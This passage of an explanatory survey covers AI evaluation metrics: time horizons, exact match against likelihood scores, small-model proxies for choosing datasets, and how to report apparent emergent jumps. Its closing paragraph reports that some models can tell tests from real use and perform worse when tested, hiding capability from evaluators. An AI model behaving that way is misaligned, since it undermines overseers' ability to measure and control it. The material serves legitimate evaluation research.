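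A k below 1 can occur even if the risk does not fall within any one task. In the example with three kinds of task, the average also falls more slowly at greater lengths, because the successes that remain come mostly from the easy kind. These two explanations cannot be separated using the average curve alone. Repeated attempts at the same task can show how uneven the difficulty is, and GPT-5's results suggest that it is very uneven. Sinha and colleagues found an effect that works in the opposite direction. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the risk rises with length and the ratio should be below 3.1, so something else must outweigh this effect in METR's data.

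Assuming constant risk still helps explain why small gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of task an agent completes, but it is a poor way to convert one horizon into another. Under that assumption, dividing Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 3.1 gives an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's curve gives a 66% success rate for tasks of that length.

### How firm the horizons are

METR's review found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. A main author on the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), says many people overstate the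 precision of the measurements.

The estimates become weaker still as agents approach the limits of the test. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. AISI has the same problem with its cybersecurity suite, where the longest task takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed every attempt at the six tasks estimated at eight hours or more, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without failures on the longest tasks, the data put no upper limit on the horizon. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates are too high to calculate a horizon without it.

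METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. That judgment is also a thresholded score, so it cannot show whether the designs are getting better.

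Errors in human completion times affect the growth rate of the horizon less than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler gives the example of stronger people attempting the harder tasks, but could not test for it with the available data.

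Even when a doubling time is accurate, each doubling may require a different amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate on Fithian's scale of difficulty would pass quickly through the flat range, so its time horizon would appear to jump.

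## Choosing and reporting a metric

An evaluator can calculate an agent's completion rate, partial score and time horizon from the same set of runs. The right metric depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

To decide whether a system is good enough to use, an evaluator should score the complete task by the standard users will apply. Wei's defence of exact match is convincing here, because an accountant has no use for a nearly correct sum. The test also needs enough trials to establish the reliability the job requires. By the rule of three, a system must pass about 300 trials without a failure for an evaluator to be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

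Comparing two versions of a system question by question makes it easier to tell whether a change improved it. Suppose the old version scores 70% on 1,000 questions and the new one 72%. If the evaluator treats these as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, as large as the gain. But if the versions disagree on only 60 questions, and the new one is right on 40 of those, the standard error is about 0.8 points and the gain is 2.6 times that. This calculation ignores random variation between training runs, which matters if the change involved retraining the model. *DataDecide* found that accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some datasets on most tasks.

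To forecast a larger model's score, a developer usually needs a continuous metric on which even small models can improve, and a tested way to convert that metric into the final score.

To determine whether something changed inside a network, researchers have to examine the mechanism and intervene on it, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition, because no benchmark score can settle the question. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of such work.

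| Score | What it needs | What it hides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A reference answer and the model's text | Progress on parts of the answer | Stays near zero on long answers; rejects correct answers in another form |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Fixed options, and the model's choice or its probabilities | How narrowly the correct option wins or loses | Guessing masks small gains; results depend on the wrong options |
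| Token edit distance | A reference answer and one way of dividing text into tokens | Which tokens are wrong, and how much they matter | Gives credit to useless answers |
| Brier score | The probability of every option | Whether a change came from the correct option or its rivals | Can improve because the model became less confident; can be hard to forecast |
| Log-likelihood of the reference answer | The model's probabilities and a reference text | Whether the model prefers a wrong answer | Penalises other correct answers; rewards familiarity with the test's style |
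| Repeated-sampling pass rate | An automatic check and many samples | Progress that never produces a pass | Counts lucky passes; costs more as success gets rarer |

### Evidence from small training runs

Developers often choose training data by training a small model on each candidate dataset and keeping the dataset whose model does best. To test this practice, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that did better with small models also gave the largest models higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

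Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and these models took about 2% of the compute of the largest ones. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling curves to several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute.

Continuous scores made much smaller models useful for ranking datasets. When the researchers scored small models by the likelihood of the answers, they correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better large model in more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks, using 0.01% of the largest models' compute. On the coding benchmarks, the small models' ordinary scores had been almost useless for this. On two maths benchmarks, likelihood predicted the ranking well only when the researchers also judged the largest models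 by likelihood, which no longer tests whether small models can predict the largest models' accuracy.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that make a benchmark useful for such decisions. They define signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training snapshots, divided by their average. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly (r = 0.79) with how often small models ranked datasets correctly, but neither signal nor noise did alone.

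They then replaced the usual score on 30 benchmarks with bits per byte, the same loss on the correct answer that Bhagia and colleagues used in their forecasts. This improved small models' rankings of datasets on 90% of the benchmarks and forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 73%. This table shows some of the largest gains and some exceptions.

| Benchmark | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score | Pairs ranked correctly, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
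|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 51% | 90% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (coding) | 68% | 95% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| PIQA | 73% | 73% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Jeopardy | 82% | 83% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD | 60% | 62% | 7.6% | 27.8% |

Heineman and colleagues' formula for correct rankings uses the same metric for the small and large models. The gains therefore seem to be in predicting the large models' bits per byte, not their accuracy. That would explain why the maths benchmarks improve so much in this study but not in the main *DataDecide* test. The forecast errors are also percentages of different quantities, and a small error in likelihood can become a large error in accuracy. So the study is good evidence that likelihood is a stable measurement, but weaker evidence that it identifies the dataset with the best eventual test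 score.

Averaging scores over training snapshots is an easier improvement. On ARC Challenge, accuracy varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 snapshots of 1-billion-parameter models. When Heineman and colleagues averaged scores over the last few snapshots of both the small and the large models, the share of correct rankings on the 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used the *DataDecide* models to test 80 other scores. They gave each small model worked solutions from a stronger model and measured how well it predicted each token. The best score was the share of solution tokens that were among the model's five most probable choices, with more weight on common tokens. It ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly with about 0.001% of the target's compute.

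This is a thresholded metric, since each token counts as either in the top five or not. It works because it averages over many tokens, so a small improvement in the model moves a few across the threshold. A score can therefore be useful at small scale without being continuous, if it has enough separate parts. But Patel and colleagues chose the best of the 80 scores after seeing the results, so 85% may be too high for a new set of models.

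They also ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, where a different score did best. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with performance. A weighted combination of all 80 scores reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights, but it needed known results from four others.

Some developers already use different scores at different stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, measures bits per byte when using small models to compare data, and uses the benchmarks' ordinary scores at larger scale.

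### When likelihood misleads

The log-likelihood of a reference answer can mislead when a question has several correct answers. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) handles this on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by averaging bits per byte over all the true answers. This average can favour the less accurate model. Suppose a question has two correct answers of equal length. One model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and another gives each 0.05. The first is right about 50% of the time and the second 10%, but their average log-likelihoods are −3.8 and −3.0, so the second looks better. Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids the problem, but only if the evaluator can list every correct answer.

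Long reasoning causes a similar difficulty. A reasoning model's chance of success is an average over all the chains of thought it might write, which are too many to list. Evaluators can instead sample chains and measure the probability of the correct answer after each. If half the chains lead to a probability of 0.99 and half to 0.0001, the model succeeds about 50% of the time, but the average log-likelihood is −4.6, which corresponds to a success rate of 1%. Averaging the probabilities or counting how often the model succeeds is better than averaging the log-likelihoods.

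If a model's developers do not publish its probabilities, counting successes may be the only option. Patel and colleagues' method can use solutions from a closed model, but it still needs probabilities from the model being tested.

Training after pretraining can also change how a model words its answers. Beforehand, a model might write "38" 60% of the time. Afterwards, it might write "The answer is 38" 90% of the time and "38" alone 2% of the time. Its success rate would rise from 60% to 92%, but the log-likelihood of the reference answer "38" would fall from −0.5 to −3.9.

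Further training can also change a model's confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that chooses between two options, always with the same confidence c, and is right a share a of the time. Its loss is

$$-a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence has a loss of 0.61. A model with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 0.93, because confident mistakes add so much to the loss. A developer who selects the model with the lower loss would get the less accurate one.

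For some common network designs, Veličković and colleagues also prove that if a model can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of one sequence of bits, it copies some other long sequences wrongly with almost the same average loss. In their experiments, they compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a single 1. The longer the string, the less a mistake on the last bit affects the average.

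A developer who relies on a substitute score may improve that score without improving performance on the task. In *DataDecide*, the total probability a model assigned to all the answer options, right and wrong, usually predicted the best dataset about as well as the probability of the correct option did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much of the task's subject matter the model has seen. If so, adding training text that resembles the test could raise the score without making the model better at choosing the right answer.

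General loss is also more reliable for comparing model designs than for comparing training datasets. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if their designs differ, but only if they were trained on the same data, so this evidence doesn't apply when comparing datasets.

Likelihood is also a poor target for text quality. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used one model to calculate the perplexity of other models' text. Among its examples, a passage of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence about an unusual subject had the highest.

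### Reporting a jump

This procedure uses a hypothetical benchmark of 200 timetable problems. Each answer has eight entries and counts as correct only if all eight are right. A laboratory tests one model at each of four sizes.

| Parameters | Exact match | 95% interval | Entries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 0–1.9% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 0–1.9% | 45% |
| 16 billion | 1.5% | 0.5–4.3% | 60% |
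| 64 billion | 39% | 33–46% | 89% |

1. **Score the same outputs in more than one way.** The share of correct entries rises from the start, so the rule that all eight must be right explains the flat stretch. But this share gains 14 points, then 15, then 29. The last step is unusually large even with partial credit.
2. **Show confidence intervals and the detection limit.** The first two models may succeed up to 1.9% of the time, so the laboratory cannot say that they lack the ability. The intervals of the three smaller models overlap, and exact match gives little basis for ranking them.
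3. **Add model sizes near the jump.** The laboratory trains a model with 32 billion parameters, which gets 88% of entries right. The rise now appears to happen between 16 and 32 billion.
4. **Repeat seeds where affordable.** Two more runs at 32 billion parameters get 62% and 65% of entries right, and two more at 64 billion get 66% and 87%. One run in three succeeded at the smaller size and two in three at the larger. Luck in training clearly matters, but six runs cannot show whether the chance of success rises with size.
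5. **Publish results for every question.** Other researchers can then try their own metrics and look for patterns. Here, they find that the weaker runs usually get the same five entries right and miss the three that fall after midnight. That suggests one missing skill, which averages would have hidden.
6. **Correct for the number of task-metric pairs searched.** The laboratory found this jump by looking through 50 tasks under four metrics, or 200 pairs. Dividing the usual 5% significance level by 200 gives 0.025%, and a rise from 3 correct answers to 78 easily passes. A rise from 25% to 34% on a 200-question multiple-choice test would not. Luck alone produces a rise that large about 2.5% of the time, or about five times in 200 such comparisons.

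The correction in the last step covers luck in the choice of questions but not luck in training, which can affect many tasks at once if the same models are tested on all of them. The laboratory should therefore repeat the test with new questions and, if possible, new training runs.

The laboratory might at first have reported that timetable planning emerges at 64 billion parameters. It can now report that some runs at 32 and 64 billion parameters learn to handle times after midnight, and that scoring by exact match makes the effect of this skill look more sudden.

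### Does smooth progress give early warning?

If progress is smooth, developers might be able to foresee dangerous abilities. van Adrichem and colleagues hope that better scaling laws will help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire such abilities. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-4. In a passage that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues quote, it said that knowing something of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. The argument needs four premises:

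1. The underlying ability improves smoothly as models grow.
2. Evaluators can measure that improvement before the ability becomes dangerous.
3. They know what level of the measurement corresponds to danger.
4. The measurement reflects how the model will behave in use.

The first premise holds for some abilities but not reliably for all. Lourie, Cho and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that choosing a metric carefully reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it. Even where the average trend is smooth, a single large training run may succeed or fail by chance.

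The second premise requires someone to choose the right quantity in advance. Patel and colleagues found no single score that worked best everywhere, and they chose among their 80 scores using existing benchmark results. No such results exist for a dangerous ability that no model yet has. Evaluators could use related tasks that models can already do, but they would have to assume that the same score also works for the dangerous ability.

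The third premise is difficult because harm may require a completed task. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last. If per-step reliability starts at 90%, it rises to 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and 53%. A forecaster who knows all the steps and the trend in per-step reliability can predict this rise, but one who counts only completed attacks has little warning. Even a perfect forecast may leave only a few model releases to prepare.

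The danger may also begin before an ordinary test can detect it. If an evaluator runs the first of these models 50 times, there is a 77% chance that every run fails. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with it has a 40% chance of at least one success. If a person can complete the steps that the model gets wrong, partial progress is already dangerous. Evaluators therefore need to measure both success on individual steps and low completion rates, and to set their warning level well below the point where most attempts succeed.

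The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), presented as the work of more than 100 experts, gives reasons for doubting the argument as a whole. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", and benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict risk. The article also attributes some of the past year's improvement to letting models use more computing power when they answer, a gain that a forecast based only on training compute would miss.

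CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that tests before deployment do not always predict how models behave in the real world. This may be because some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, an ability described in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If a model performs worse when it detects a test, its scores can follow a smooth trend that stays below what it can do in use, whichever metric the evaluator chooses.
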